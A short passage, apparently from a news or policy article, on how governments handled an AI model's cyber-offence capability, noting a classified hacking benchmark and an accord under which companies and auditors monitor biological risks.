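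This threat was easier to respond to because software flaws are familiar, banks have dealt with regulators about cyber risk for years, and everybody knew that the flaws had to be found and repaired. Anthropic also kept the model from the public, which gave the government time that it did not have with ChatGPT. A sudden advance in a model's ability to help with biological weapons would be a harder test. The classified benchmark measures only hacking, and under the accord the companies and their auditors watch for biological risks.
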